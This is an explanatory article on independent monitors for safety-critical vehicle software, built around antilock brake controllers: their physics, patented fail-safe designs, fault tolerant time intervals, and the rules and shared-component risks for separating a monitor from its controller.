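# Third-party monitors for safety-critical software: the antilock brake controller as a model

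## What does an antilock brake system do, and why must its software be watched?

An antilock brake system (ABS) is a computer-controlled addition to a vehicle's brakes that keeps the wheels turning during a hard stop. It lowers the brake pressure at any wheel that is about to stop rotating, however hard the driver is pressing the pedal. The software can therefore reduce braking even when the driver is demanding more, and in many designs a second, simpler circuit can switch the software off if it malfunctions.

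A controller is the hardware and software that decides on an action and commands it, such as releasing a brake. A monitor is a component that checks the controller's behaviour and can stop it, but does not do the controller's job. Most monitors come from the company that makes the controller. A third-party monitor is built or run by someone else.

### Why a locked wheel is dangerous

A car accelerates, brakes and steers through four patches of rubber, each about the size of a hand. According to *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator, each tyre can supply only a certain maximum horizontal force, which depends on the load it carries and the friction of the surface. Braking and steering share that limited force.

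How much of it a braking tyre can use depends on slip, the gap between the car's speed and the speed at which the wheel's rim is turning:

slip = (v − ωr) / v

Here v is the speed of the car, ω the wheel's rate of rotation and r its rolling radius. Take a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on wheels with a radius of 0.30 metres. A freely rolling wheel turns at 100 radians per second. If the brake slows it to 85, the rim moves at 25.5 metres per second and slip is 4.5 / 30, or 15 percent. A locked wheel has a rim speed of zero and a slip of 100 percent. (Some engineers divide by the rim speed instead, which gives 17.6 percent for the same braked wheel and no finite value for a locked one.)

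As slip increases from zero, the braking force rises steeply, peaks at around 10 to 20 percent slip on an ordinary hard road, then falls as slip approaches 100 percent. Becker and colleagues call the range below the peak stable and the range above it unstable. The brake applies a torque that slows the wheel, while friction with the road applies an opposing torque that keeps it turning. Below the peak, a little more braking produces a little more slip, which increases the friction, and the wheel settles at a slightly lower speed. Above the peak, more slip reduces the friction, so the wheel slows further, which reduces the friction again, and very soon the wheel stops.

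When wheels lock, losing control of the car's direction is often a bigger problem than losing braking force. Friction on a sliding tyre acts directly against its motion, whichever way the tyre points, so if the front wheels are locked, the car will keep going straight even when the driver steers hard left. Locked rear wheels are worse. *Brake systems* (Ellims, 2021) describes how the back of the car drifts sideways because almost nothing resists it, while the front wheels, still rolling, generate a sideways force that increases the car's angle. The larger angle makes the slide worse, and this continues until the car has spun.

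Test results mostly bear this out. Ellims cites track tests for the US regulator in which cars with antilock brakes stopped shorter on most surfaces, with loose gravel the exception. When testers disabled the antilock function, every car yawed out of its lane in a panic stop on a road with good grip on one side and poor grip on the other. Some antilock programs deliberately let the wheels lock in snow or sand, where locking can shorten the stop. A locked wheel alone therefore doesn't prove that the controller has failed, which makes a monitor harder to design.

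### The parts and the cycle

A sensor at each wheel measures how fast the wheel is turning. An electronic control unit reads the sensors, runs the antilock program and commands a hydraulic block called the modulator, which sits between the pedal and the wheels. For each brake, the modulator has an inlet valve that lets pressure from the driver's foot reach the brake and an outlet valve that lets fluid escape from it. A pump in the same block can raise the pressure without the driver's help. Stability control, a later function that brakes single wheels to keep a car on course, needs that ability. The antilock function typically doesn't brake harder than the driver has asked.

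In ordinary driving the inlet valve stays open, the outlet valve stays shut, and the car has plain hydraulic brakes. When a wheel begins to slow too quickly, the control unit runs through a cycle:

1. Hold: the inlet valve closes, so pressing the pedal harder no longer raises the pressure at that wheel.
2. Release: if the wheel keeps slowing, the outlet valve opens, the pressure falls and the road spins the wheel back up.
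3. Rebuild: the outlet valve closes, the inlet valve reopens, and the pressure climbs until the wheel again nears its limit.

Ellims puts the rate at 10 to 20 cycles a second. Bosch, the German supplier that brought the modern system to market, advertises up to 40. At 15 cycles a second, the car in the example travels two metres per cycle, so an error lasting one second spans 30 metres.

The control unit measures the speed of each wheel but has no direct reading of the car's speed, v. The program estimates v from those same wheel speeds and refines the result with checks on such things as steering angle and brake force. The estimate is usually very good, but when it is wrong, the calculated slip is wrong too. Suppose the car is moving at 30 metres per second and one wheel's rim at 22.5, a slip of 25 percent and well past the peak. If the estimate has fallen to 25 because all four wheels are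 slowing together on ice, the calculated slip is 10 percent, which looks safe. Now suppose the rim is moving at 28.5, a harmless 5 percent slip, and the estimate has risen to 36. The calculated slip is almost 21 percent, and the brake appears to need releasing. Real programs also use the wheel's deceleration, which catches many such cases, but they still infer the slip rather than measure it.

Ellims relays an example from a specialist in vehicle dynamics. A car was braking as it crossed a step in some road works, where a crew had stripped off the old surface. The wheels briefly left the ground and locked because nothing was turning them. The program treated this as a sudden loss of friction and opened the outlet valves, which in effect disabled the brakes. This is a second-hand account of one car, but no part had broken and the processor had run its program as written, so a monitor that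 only checked for a broken processor would not have detected the problem.

### Two ways to do harm

The antilock function can hurt people by releasing a brake that the driver needs, or by failing to release a wheel that has locked. Becker and colleagues trace both failures to ordinary causes. In one of their examples, the program repeats its last command until new data arrives. If that command was to lower the pressure and the wheel-speed signal is late, the pressure keeps falling after the wheel has recovered. Recall notices describe faults of both types in cars on the road.

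Wrongful release is a worse failure than not acting. With no current, springs hold the inlet valve open and the outlet valve shut, so a controller that fails to act still leaves the driver with the base brakes, the ordinary hydraulic brakes that work from the pedal. These stop the car normally in nearly all stops, and in the rare stop that locks a wheel, easing off the pedal frees it. A wrongful release can happen in any stop, and pressing harder does not help because the inlet valve is shut.

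The government study does not make this ranking itself. It follows ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics, which grades hazards by how severe, frequent and controllable the dangerous situation is, with D as the highest level. Loss of steering through wheel lock-up and loss of braking are both graded D, so the grades cannot show which is worse. The study's remedies are better evidence for the ranking. For a serious hardware fault or a fault in the control unit, Becker and colleagues suggest disabling all the electronic functions and leaving the mechanical service brake. This accepts some risk of a locked wheel in order to remove a controller that might behave unpredictably.

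Plain brakes are the safe state, a condition the system can enter after a fault without unacceptable danger. This state is unusually easy to reach, because a device only has to cut the current to the valves and needs no braking logic to do so. Ellims calls this approach "fail silent", meaning that the antilock function stops and a dashboard lamp comes on to alert the driver.

The antilock function tracks the wheels and overrides the driver's brake pressure. The monitor checks the antilock function and can shut it off, which restores the driver's brake pressure. To the driver, the antilock function looks like a safety supervisor, and in a sense it is one, but in monitoring terms it is the controller.

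### How reliability decided the technology's fate

Engineers understood the benefit of antilock brakes decades before they could sell them. The historian Ann Johnson's *Hitting the Brakes* (2009) follows the work through many detours and dead ends, from patents of the 1930s to the launch by Daimler and Bosch in 1978. The British firm Dunlop built a mechanical system, Maxaret, for aircraft in the 1950s, and a version of it went into the Jensen FF, a sports car of 1966. Jensen made about 320 of the cars, according to Digital Trends' *ABS brakes helped airlines make more money before they helped you stop*. At the end of the 1960s, Kelsey-Hayes supplied Ford with a system that acted only on the rear wheels, so the front wheels could still lock and leave the driver unable to steer. Bendix and Chrysler then produced a computerised four-wheel system for the 1971 Imperial. It could cycle the brakes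 up to four times a second. Chrysler stressed, as a selling point, that the car would brake normally if the system shut down.

All three failed commercially, while Bosch's became the dominant design by the 1980s. In *Unpacking reliability*, Johnson (2001) attributes the difference to how people negotiated standards of reliable performance for a new kind of device, a matter as much social as technical. Digital Trends blames the price of the Bendix system, $351.50 on a $6,044 car, and buyers who did not want it. Ellims gives much of the credit to the growth in transistors per chip during the 1970s. Bosch says its engineers spent nine years on the design. These accounts are compatible, and the record on private cars is not enough to determine how much weight each deserves.

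American trucks are a clearer case, because the government pushed manufacturers to adopt antilock brakes. From 1975 a federal rule, Standard No. 121, required new air-braked trucks to stop from 60 mph (97 km/h) within a set distance, without leaving a 12-foot lane and without locking a wheel for more than a moment. The regulator first proposed a distance of 217 feet and, after repeated complaints, raised it to 293. The truck builder Paccar and the truckers' trade association challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. The rule did not name antilock brakes, but the court concluded that manufacturers could not meet it without them. In April 1978 the court held the 60-mph stopping distances invalid and suspended the antilock requirement until the regulator could show that the equipment was reliable in use.

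The judgment in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Ely, 1978) describes failures of antilock brakes in service. One haulage company spot-checked its trailers and found 65 percent of the antilock devices malfunctioning; a later check found 48 percent. In its own check, General Motors found 59 percent of units not working. Ely acknowledged that the samples were small. Radio interference made some brakes fail without warning. Some warning lamps stayed dark when the system had failed. Others flashed continuously, and drivers or fleet managers sometimes disconnected them. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices themselves on delivery.

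To meet the short stopping distances, manufacturers had fitted much stronger front brakes and relied on the antilock device to stop them from locking the wheels. The industry argued that a truck whose antilock device had failed was therefore more dangerous than an old truck that never had one, because it could jackknife, pull to one side or lose its steering. This is the most important part of the case for the theory of monitors, because switching off a faulty controller is safe only if the brakes are safe without it. On the evidence before the court, the brakes on these trucks were not. Ely held that the regulator had to make reasonably sure its rules did not leave the roads more dangerous than before, and he faulted it for doing no compliance testing in the year after the rule took effect. He did not doubt the antilock device itself, "when perfected".

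The regulator rejected part of this diagnosis. In a letter for the agency, *FMVSS Interpretation*, Levin (1978) denied that antilock systems could reduce highway safety but conceded that workshops could now lawfully disconnect them. A year later, in the agency's reply to a senator, also titled *FMVSS Interpretation*, Berndt (1979) blamed manufacturers that had chosen faulty designs and noted that investigations had contributed to several recalls. By then the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. In *Electronic Control Systems for Ground Vehicles*, Hayes and Megginson (1979) described the spread of antilock systems in the United States as "interrupted" and expected Europe and Japan to take the lead.

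## How does the monitor inside an antilock brake controller work?

In 1989, eleven years after a US court suspended the antilock requirement for trucks, the engineering company Rockwell International applied for a patent on an antilock controller with a built-in monitor. *Antilock brake controller with fail-safe microprocessor* (Kramer, Tousignant and Turner) describes a main microprocessor that runs the antilock program and a much simpler "fail-safe" microprocessor that can stop the main one from releasing the brakes. The patent is a good worked example because it gives time limits and explains what the inventors thought was wrong with earlier monitors. But it reports no tests, and a patent need not match anything a company sold, so it is better evidence of how engineers reasoned about the problem than of how well their solution worked.

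### Two processors and one switch

The main microprocessor receives a signal from a wheel-speed sensor and compares the wheel's speed with a reference curve. If the wheel slows faster than the curve allows, it is about to lock, and the processor sends a release signal to a drive circuit. The drive circuit feeds current to a solenoid, an electromagnetic coil that opens a valve and lowers the brake pressure. Rockwell's drawing has one release valve per channel, while the car system described earlier has an inlet valve and an outlet valve. In both systems, the driver controls the brake when no current flows.

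The drive circuit can deliver current only when another switch, the enable switch, is closed, and the monitor holds this switch closed. A release therefore requires both a command from the main processor and a closed enable switch, so the monitor can prevent a release but cannot cause one.

The monitor receives a regular pulse from the main processor over a status line and reads whether the solenoid has current over a feedback line from the drive circuit. It does not read the wheel speeds or calculate braking, so it cannot judge whether a particular release is right. Kramer and colleagues suggest using a one-bit microprocessor, a very simple chip that handles a single on/off value at a time. They want it to differ in type from the main processor so that one kind of error is less likely to affect both. The same chip can check several valves, such as those on each axle of a truck.

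The main processor has two feedback lines of its own, one from the drive circuit and one from the enable switch, so the two processors read the state of the valve current on separate wires. If the monitor got this information through the main processor, any error in the main processor's reading would also reach the monitor.

Kramer and colleagues complain that the fail-safe circuit in the design they treat as typical, Byrne and colleagues' *Electronic control unit for an anti-skid braking system*, depends on the microcomputer. The circuit blocks the valve drive by default, and the microcomputer keeps the block lifted by sending regular pulses. Kramer and colleagues describe a fuse in the drive circuit that blows if the pulses stop. As long as the pulses arrive, however, the fail-safe circuit does nothing, whatever is happening at the valve. Kramer and colleagues also call such analogue circuits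 too slow, but they give no measurements, and patent applicants have an incentive to make earlier inventions look bad. The complaint about dependence is better supported, since in Byrne's own claim the microcomputer's pulses hold the fail-safe circuit disabled.

To keep a damaged wire from releasing the brake, Rockwell switches the solenoid on its high-voltage side. The wire from the switch to the coil therefore carries 12 volts only during a release. If that wire chafes and touches the vehicle's frame, the current goes to the frame instead of the coil, and the brake stays on. If the coil were permanently connected to 12 volts and the switch completed the path to the frame, the same chafed wire would complete the path by itself, and the brake would release and stay released.

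### Pulses in both directions

The first of the monitor's two routines checks the status line. The main processor sends a pulse once per cycle of its control loop or, in a variant, after an internal self-test. If no pulse arrives within a set time, the monitor stops enabling the switch and the antilock function shuts down. The patent does not specify the length of that time.

The monitor could fail too, so Kramer and colleagues designed the enable switch to open if the monitor freezes. The monitor sends a stream of pulses to the switch through a capacitor, which passes a changing voltage and blocks a steady one. The circuit behind the capacitor adds the pulses up into a voltage high enough to keep the switch closed, and this voltage drains away when the pulses stop. If the monitor freezes, whether its output is high or low, the pulses stop, the switch opens, and the driver has ordinary brakes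 without antilock control. A steady voltage would be the simplest way to hold the switch closed, but a monitor that froze with that voltage on would go on approving every release for the rest of the journey.

A monitor could still fail in a way that leaves the switch closed. A chip whose program had gone wrong might keep toggling its output without reading its inputs. This is less likely than a freeze, and the program's two short routines leave few places for such an error.

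### The limit on how long a valve may stay on

The second routine is a timer. It starts when current reaches the solenoid, and if the current is still on after 200 milliseconds, the monitor opens the enable switch. The inventors chose this limit because the antilock program doesn't need a longer release at low speeds, so a longer one indicates a fault. The limit is also longer than a whole antilock cycle, which takes 50 to 100 milliseconds at the 10 to 20 cycles a second that Ellims gives.

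On a slippery road at high speed, a wheel can need much longer to regain its speed, and Kramer and colleagues allow for releases of up to 3 seconds. A fixed limit of 200 milliseconds would cause a nuisance trip, shutting down the antilock function when nothing dangerous was wrong and the driver needed it. Raising the limit to 3 seconds would make the timer almost useless on a dry road. Instead, they have the main processor switch the current off for an instant about every 60 milliseconds during a long release. Each interruption resets the timer and, they state, is too short to affect the release. Three resets fall within each 200-millisecond window, so the main processor can miss two in a row without causing a trip.

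The interruption must come before the timer expires, because it resets the timer. The follow-up patent, *Antilock brake controller* (Kramer, Tousignant and Turner, 1991), repeats the description with the same figures, but one of its claims swaps them, putting the interruption after 200 milliseconds and setting the timer to 60. A monitor built to that claim would cancel every release that lasted longer than 60 milliseconds, because the timer would expire well before the interruption that should reset it. The swap looks like a drafting slip.

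Because of the interruptions, the timer checks that something is still actively controlling the valve, not how long the release lasts in total. A main processor that keeps interrupting the current can hold a brake off for 3 seconds or 30 without the monitor stopping it. The timer catches a stuck output or a frozen program, because neither can produce the interruptions. But a program that is running normally and has wrongly concluded that the road is icy will produce them all, and the monitor will allow the release.

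Ellims's example of the car at the road works is a failure of this kind. Rockwell's monitor would not have prevented it as long as the program treated the road as slippery and pulsed the valve accordingly.

### A stuck release from start to finish

Suppose a car is braking hard on a dry road at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). One wheel comes close to locking, so the main processor signals a release. Its output to the drive circuit then sticks in the "on" position, while the rest of the processor works normally.

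1. At 0 milliseconds, current reaches the solenoid, the valve opens and the brake pressure falls. The monitor reads the current on its feedback line and starts its timer.
2. At about 50 milliseconds (an assumed figure), the wheel has recovered and the program orders the valve shut. The output does not change, so the valve stays open. On its own feedback line, the main processor can read that the current is still on, but it has no direct control over the enable switch.
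3. The status pulses continue, because the program is still running. A monitor that relied on them alone would detect nothing.
4. At 200 milliseconds, the timer runs out and the monitor stops sending pulses to the enable switch.
5. The stored level drains away, the switch opens and the solenoid loses its current, even though the main processor's output is still on. The valve closes, pressure returns to the brake, and the driver is left with the base brakes.

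The patent gives no figure for the last step. The total is 200 milliseconds plus the time it takes for the stored level to drain, the valve to move and the pressure to build up.

The cost of the delay is easy to work out. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop:

30² / (2 × 8) = 56 metres

While the brakes are fully released, the car keeps rolling at nearly constant speed, so a release of t seconds at speed v adds about v × t metres to the stopping distance. A release of a tenth of a second adds 3 metres at the start of a stop from 30 metres per second, but half a metre once the car has slowed to 5 metres per second. If a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6 metres more than the available distance to stop, it will hit the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 6), or 9.8 metres per second.

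| Brakes fully released for | Extra distance | Speed at the point where the car should have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | 35 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 56 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 79 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | 108 km/h (braking has not begun) |

These figures are a worst case because they assume that every brake releases completely. If only one channel is stuck, the other brakes keep working and the loss is smaller. Even so, the speeds in the last column rise quickly for short delays. A delay of a tenth of a second is enough to turn a stop just short of an obstacle into a collision at 25 km/h.

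### The time between fault and harm

Engineers have a name for the time that a monitor has to work with. As Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, report, the ISO 26262 standard defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Becker and colleagues split it into the time needed to detect the fault and the time needed to reach a safe state. A monitor works in time only if

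detection time + reaction time ≤ fault tolerant time interval

A dangerous failure that the monitor does not stop in time counts as a missed fault, even if the monitor detects it a moment later. When a check runs periodically, a fault can go undetected for up to the full interval between checks.

Becker and colleagues say the interval for brake systems is typically 150 to 250 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 4.5 to 7.5 metres in that time with its brakes fully released. Rockwell's timer, set long before the standard existed, takes 200 milliseconds to detect a fault. That is too slow for a 150-millisecond interval, and a 250-millisecond interval leaves 50 milliseconds for the switch, the valve and the brake fluid (or air, on a truck) to respond.

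The same study also discusses watchdogs, timers that a program has to reset regularly to show that it is still running in the right order. It puts their limit at perhaps 300 to 500 milliseconds, which is longer than the typical interval. A watchdog this slow cannot be the only protection against a processor that freezes in the middle of a release. Some faster check has to limit the valve itself, as Rockwell's timer does. Becker and colleagues present all these numbers as rough orders of magnitude that depend on the design, and they leave most of the deadlines in their 198 safety requirements for the manufacturer to fill in.

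How a manufacturer should set these values is less settled than the definition suggests. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. In the stuck-valve example, the danger could begin as soon as the pressure falls, once the car has lost 3 metres, or when a collision becomes unavoidable, and each choice gives a different interval. Jones and colleagues propose a trademarked hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from such things as distance, relative speed and road conditions. Engineers inject a fault, measure the time until the score crosses a threshold, and take the shortest time over all the driving situations considered. This makes the measurement repeatable, but choosing the threshold still requires judgement.

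The interval also has to shorten as speed rises. If a release may add at most 6 metres to the stopping distance, it can last 6 / v, which is 0.2 seconds at 30 metres per second and 0.6 seconds at 10. But Kramer and colleagues need long releases at high speed on slippery roads. A 3-second release at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres. On ice, where a car braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop, this adds a fifth to the stopping distance. On dry asphalt it more than doubles it. A monitor that does not measure friction has to allow the 3-second release on both surfaces.

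### Two computers that must agree

A different approach is to run the antilock calculation twice. *Multiple control circuit*, a patent that dates back to a 1988 application, describes two microcomputers that receive the same wheel-speed signals and run the same program in step, so they should always issue identical commands. A decision circuit uses these commands to set the valve signals, and two comparators check those signals against each computer's commands. If a mismatch lasts longer than 8 milliseconds, a relay cuts power to the valves.

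The short delay prevents nuisance trips, since electrical noise or a slight lag between the computers produces brief differences all the time. During those 8 milliseconds the car still needs brakes, and the inventors' main idea concerns what it gets. For each front wheel, the decision circuit follows the rule

I = I₀ × I₁ and E = I × E₀ × E₁

where I is 1 if the inlet valve receives current (and shuts), E is 1 if the outlet valve receives current (and opens), and the subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the two computers. A front brake releases only if both computers order it. The rear wheels follow the opposite rule, so if one computer orders a release and the other wants to hold or raise the pressure, the rear brakes release.

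The inventors explain the difference between front and rear by the way a car's weight shifts forward under braking. The front brakes supply 70 to 80 percent of the braking force, so a wrongful release there lengthens the stopping distance most. Locked rear wheels can make the car spin, so at the rear the circuit favours less pressure. No working computer should order the inlet and the outlet open at the same time. If either computer does, the decision circuit ignores both computers' orders and gives every affected wheel the driver's full pressure.

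This design responds to a stuck release much faster than Rockwell's does. The comparators read the valve signals after amplification, so a drive circuit that has stuck on causes a mismatch with both computers, and the relay cuts the power after 8 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second the car covers 24 centimetres in that time. The design also catches a computer that is running but calculating wrongly, which Rockwell's monitor cannot do. If one computer miscalculates the slip and orders a needless release, the other computer's output won't match.

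However, the comparison cannot detect a mistake that both computers make. Both receive the same wheel-speed signals through the same input stage and converter, so a wrong reading reaches both. Both also run the same program, so an error in it produces the same wrong answer in each. At the step in the road works, both computers would have released the brakes, and the comparison would have found no difference between them.

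Kramer and colleagues had already raised a version of this objection against a design by Matsuda, in which identical processors control different wheels and check each other. They argue that radio interference or a fluctuating power supply affects identical processors in exactly the same way. This is plausible, though "exactly" is too strong, because two chips on one board do not receive quite the same interference at the same instant. Duplicate computers do catch random faults that affect only one chip, such as a failed memory cell.

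Another weak point is that, according to the patent's description, the computers themselves decide whether a mismatch has lasted long enough to count, so a faulty computer has some influence over its own shutdown. A watchdog signal partly covers this by turning off all the valve outputs, regardless of the computers' decision, if one of the computers runs out of control.

### Channels that check each other

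WABCO Westinghouse's *Safety circuit arrangement for wheel anti-skid brake control system*, a patent granted in 1977, predates the use of microprocessors to run the antilock program. Each wheel had its own channel of electronic circuits, and each channel had a safety circuit that checked it. Integrated circuits then made it cheaper to put all the circuits for one wheel, including the safety circuit, on a single chip. A fault that disabled the chip would also disable the circuit meant to detect the fault.

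To fix this, the company put the safety circuit that checks the left wheel's channel on the right wheel's chip, and vice versa. When one chip fails, the circuit that should report the failure is on the chip that still works. The swap costs almost nothing because the number of parts stays the same.

Each safety circuit checks five signals from the opposite channel. The wheel speed and the estimated vehicle speed must stay within upper and lower limits. A signal showing that the wheel is speeding up again must not last too long. The supply voltage must be right, and the valves must not stay energised for more than 2.5 seconds on the front axle or 5 seconds on the rear. A circuit that finds a fault stores it and turns on a warning lamp. About 20 seconds later, a switch cuts the power to both channels.

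Because of the delay, the monitor protects the next stop, not the one during which a valve fails. A stop from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes less than 4 seconds. If a front valve sticks open at the start of that stop, the lamp comes on after 2.5 seconds, but the power stays on until long after the car has stopped, so the driver makes the whole stop without one front brake. If the front brakes supply 75 percent of the force and the other tyres cannot make up the difference, the car loses three-eighths of its braking. It then slows at 5 metres per second squared, pulls to one side and stops in 90 metres instead of 56.

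The controller has its own protection against releasing the brakes wrongly. Each channel estimates the vehicle's speed by taking the higher of two wheel readings, then compares its estimate with the other channel's and uses the lower one. An estimate that is too high could make a channel calculate slip where there is none, but with this check both channels' estimates would have to be too high for that to happen.

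The table compares how the designs handle the same faults. It is based on the patents' descriptions because none of the three patents reports a test.

| Fault | Kramer and colleagues (Rockwell) | *Multiple control circuit* | WABCO Westinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A processor or chip stops working | Caught when the status pulses stop | Caught by the watchdog or the comparison | Caught by the circuit on the other chip, power off about 20 s later |
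| Release output stuck on | Cut off after 200 ms | Cut off after 8 ms | Warning after 2.5 or 5 s, power off about 20 s later |
| One processor calculates wrongly | Missed if it keeps pulsing the valve | Cut off after 8 ms | Missed unless a signal leaves its limits |
| Wheel-speed reading wrong but believable | Missed | Missed, as both computers receive it | Missed |
| Mistake in the design of the antilock logic | Missed if the valve signals look normal | Missed, as both computers share it | Missed if the signals stay within limits |
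| Valve jammed open by dirt | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three miss the jammed valve because they read electrical signals rather than the pressure in the brake. Becker and colleagues require diagnostics for valves stuck open or closed, so a modern system also needs evidence of what the valve has done, such as a pressure reading or the wheel's response.

### Four kinds of check

The checks in these patents and others of the period fall into four kinds. Each kind tests something different about the controller, and some require the monitor to contain more than others.

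Rockwell's status pulse and every watchdog check whether the program is running. This check needs only a timer and no information about brakes, so it would work on almost any computer. It catches a program that has crashed or become stuck in a loop, but not one that runs smoothly and does the wrong thing. What a pulse shows depends on its source. If an independent clock circuit on the chip produces it, the pulse can continue after the antilock program has stopped. If the program emits it at the end of each complete control cycle, the pulse shows that the cycle finished. If it follows a self-test, as in Rockwell's variant, it shows that the processor also passed the test.

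The two microcomputers and their comparators are the clearest example of checking whether two results agree. This check needs no limits chosen in advance and catches errors of any size, including those too small for a limit to catch. It does need a second copy of the whole calculation, so engineers looked for savings. In Bosch's *Anti-block control system test*, two safety circuits serve a controller with four channels. The check can only catch errors that the two sources don't share. Two computers could catch a programming mistake if they ran different programs, or a bad reading if they had separate sensors.

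The monitor checks whether a signal is plausible, given how cars behave. If three wheels turn at 30 metres per second and the fourth reads zero while the driver's foot is off the brake, the sensor has almost certainly failed. *Brake antilock system with monitor circuitry* describes a design built from individual transistors that compares how fast each wheel-speed signal is changing with the average for all the wheels and reports a fault if one deviates too far. *Anti-skid brake control system with fail-safe arrangement* (1983) uses pairs of sensor and control signals that occur only in certain combinations when the system is working properly. Any other combination disables the antilock function.

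A plausibility check has trouble detecting signals that are wrong but believable. Becker and colleagues say that diagnostics must cover sensor readings that are out of range, stuck on one value, or offset, meaning always a little too high or too low. An out-of-range reading can be detected on its own, but an offset can be detected only by comparing the reading with something else. In the road-works case, comparing the wheels with one another would not have revealed the error, because they all slowed together. Comparing their speeds with an accelerometer reading might have, because the car's body cannot slow down as fast as a wheel in the air. Kramer and colleagues mention such a comparison as one way for the controller to detect a locking wheel, but they do not include it in the monitor.

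A limit check tests whether the controller's command stays within set limits, such as Rockwell's 200 milliseconds or WABCO's 2.5 and 5 seconds. Because it checks the controller's output, whereas a plausibility check examines the input, the monitor can work without identifying why the controller issued the command. The same timer stops a long release whether the cause is a stuck transistor, a bad sensor or a programming mistake. However, the limit must allow everything the controller may legitimately do, so a short but needless release passes, and so does a series of them.

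Setting a limit involves the most direct trade-off between the two kinds of monitoring error. A shorter limit cuts off a stuck valve sooner but causes more nuisance trips on ice. Kramer and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by requiring the interruptions, which a stuck output cannot produce. Their 200-millisecond timer limits short releases and, during long ones, serves as a second "is it running?" check at the valve.

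The four checks can all look at the same fault at different points, and real systems combine them. *Fail-safe system in anti-skid brake control system for automotive vehicles* (1991) describes a system that checks the valve coils for broken and shorted wires, the wheel-speed sensors for inaccuracy, the battery for high or low voltage, and the pump. When it finds a fault, it cuts power to the valves and also sets their control signals to the position for full driver pressure, so that if one measure fails, the other remains in place. It can also record the type of fault for the mechanic.

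A monitor may go years before it has a real fault to detect, and a comparator that has failed in the "agree" position looks the same as a working one that has found no fault. Engineers therefore test the monitor as well. In Bosch's *Anti-block control system test*, the circuit that compares the control signals in normal use also compares signals during a test cycle. *Brake antilock system with monitor circuitry* lights the warning lamp before the engine starts so that the driver can see that the bulb works, a check that was not available to the truck drivers of the 1970s whose lamps stayed dark.

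## What makes a monitor separate from the system it watches?

An antilock monitor is separate if no failure of the controller can stop the monitor from detecting the failure or acting on it. Without separation, a fault that the monitor was built to catch can also disable or mislead the monitor, causing the monitor to miss it. Separation does not address faults that the monitor lacks the information to detect.

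A monitor can act independently of the system it watches but still depend on that system to detect faults. Rockwell's monitor can act independently because the main processor cannot hold the enable switch closed. Its fault detection is only partly independent, because a faulty main processor that keeps interrupting the valve current also keeps resetting the monitor's timer.

Nobody can test every way in which a processor might fail, so engineers rely mostly on rules about how to build the pair.

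### Koopman's two rules

Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gives two rules for what he calls a monitor-actuator pair. The "actuator" is the controller, the processor that computes the command.

1. Every monitor function must run on a separate microcontroller or other isolated hardware, so that an error in the controller cannot corrupt the monitor.
2. When the monitor detects a fault, it must deal with the fault regardless of what the controller does or fails to do.

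Under the second rule, the monitor cannot rely on a program on the controller to receive a reset request and carry it out, because nothing happens if that program has crashed. Koopman suggests a hardware line that resets the controller and moves the throttle or valve to a safe position. The controller must have no way to block this, whatever a software defect makes it do. He reasons that a component known to be defective cannot be relied on for anything, including storing a fault code.

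His own example is an electronic throttle. The monitor reads the controller's output and its inputs, such as the position of the brake pedal. It checks that the controller is still running and that the commanded throttle opening is reasonable for those inputs, and resets the controller if either check fails.

Koopman (2014) discloses in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that he testified for the plaintiffs against Toyota, so he had some reason to state the rules strictly, but the rules rest on documents much older than the lawsuit. DO-178B, the aviation industry's 1992 software standard, accepts a monitor as protection only under several conditions, including that the monitor and its protective mechanism are "not rendered inoperative by the same failure condition" that causes the hazard. In 1995 MISRA, a motor-industry body that writes guidelines for vehicle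 software, asked for "truly independent detection and reaction to errors".

The aviation clause requires a result without specifying how to achieve it, while Koopman's first rule prescribes the method. The clause as worded is also narrower than the separation test. Suppose an error in a brake controller silently disables the monitor in March, and a different error releases a brake in June. The design meets the clause because the June failure did not disable the monitor, but the driver has no protection. The standard's other conditions may rule out this case, but the separation test does so directly because it covers every failure of the controller.

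### What the two can share

A common-cause failure is one event or error that disables or misleads both the controller and the monitor. Anything the two share can be a source of such failures, but some are harmless. If a power supply that feeds both processors fails completely, both stop, but the valves also lose current and the driver still has the base brakes. A supply that sags just enough to make both processors miscalculate is worse, because the valves may stay powered.

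Most real designs share some parts and separate others. In the 2005 Toyota Camry, a main processor controlled the throttle and a second processor monitored it. NASA (2011), in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, reports that each processor had its own oscillator, which set its clock. But the throttle electronics had one voltage regulator chip with a common 5-volt supply, and the pedal signals passed through a converter on the monitor's chip before reaching the main processor.

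The table takes the shared items in turn. Examples that name no company or source are illustrations.

| Shared item | Common-cause failure it lets through | Brake or throttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Damage, overheating or a manufacturing defect stops both | WABCO Westinghouse faced this when one chip could hold a wheel's brake circuits and the safety circuit that checked them |
| Clock | Both run slow, so a timing check uses the same wrong time | At half speed, a 200 ms limit on a release really lasts 400 ms, which costs up to 6 m more at 30 m/s |
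| Power supply | A voltage dip or spike upsets both at the same moment | Both brake processors misread their inputs during a dip and leave a valve powered |
| Memory | The controller overwrites the monitor's data | A runaway antilock program changes the monitor's limit from 200 ms to 20 s |
| Sensors | A wrong but believable reading misleads both | Two electrical faults in an accelerator pedal look like a driver pressing it, a case that NASA analysed |
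| Requirements | Both lack the same case | The specification does not mention wheels leaving the ground, so both programs treat the event as ice |
| Development team | Both contain the same misunderstanding | The team misreads a data sheet and both programs take "valve open" to mean "valve closed" |

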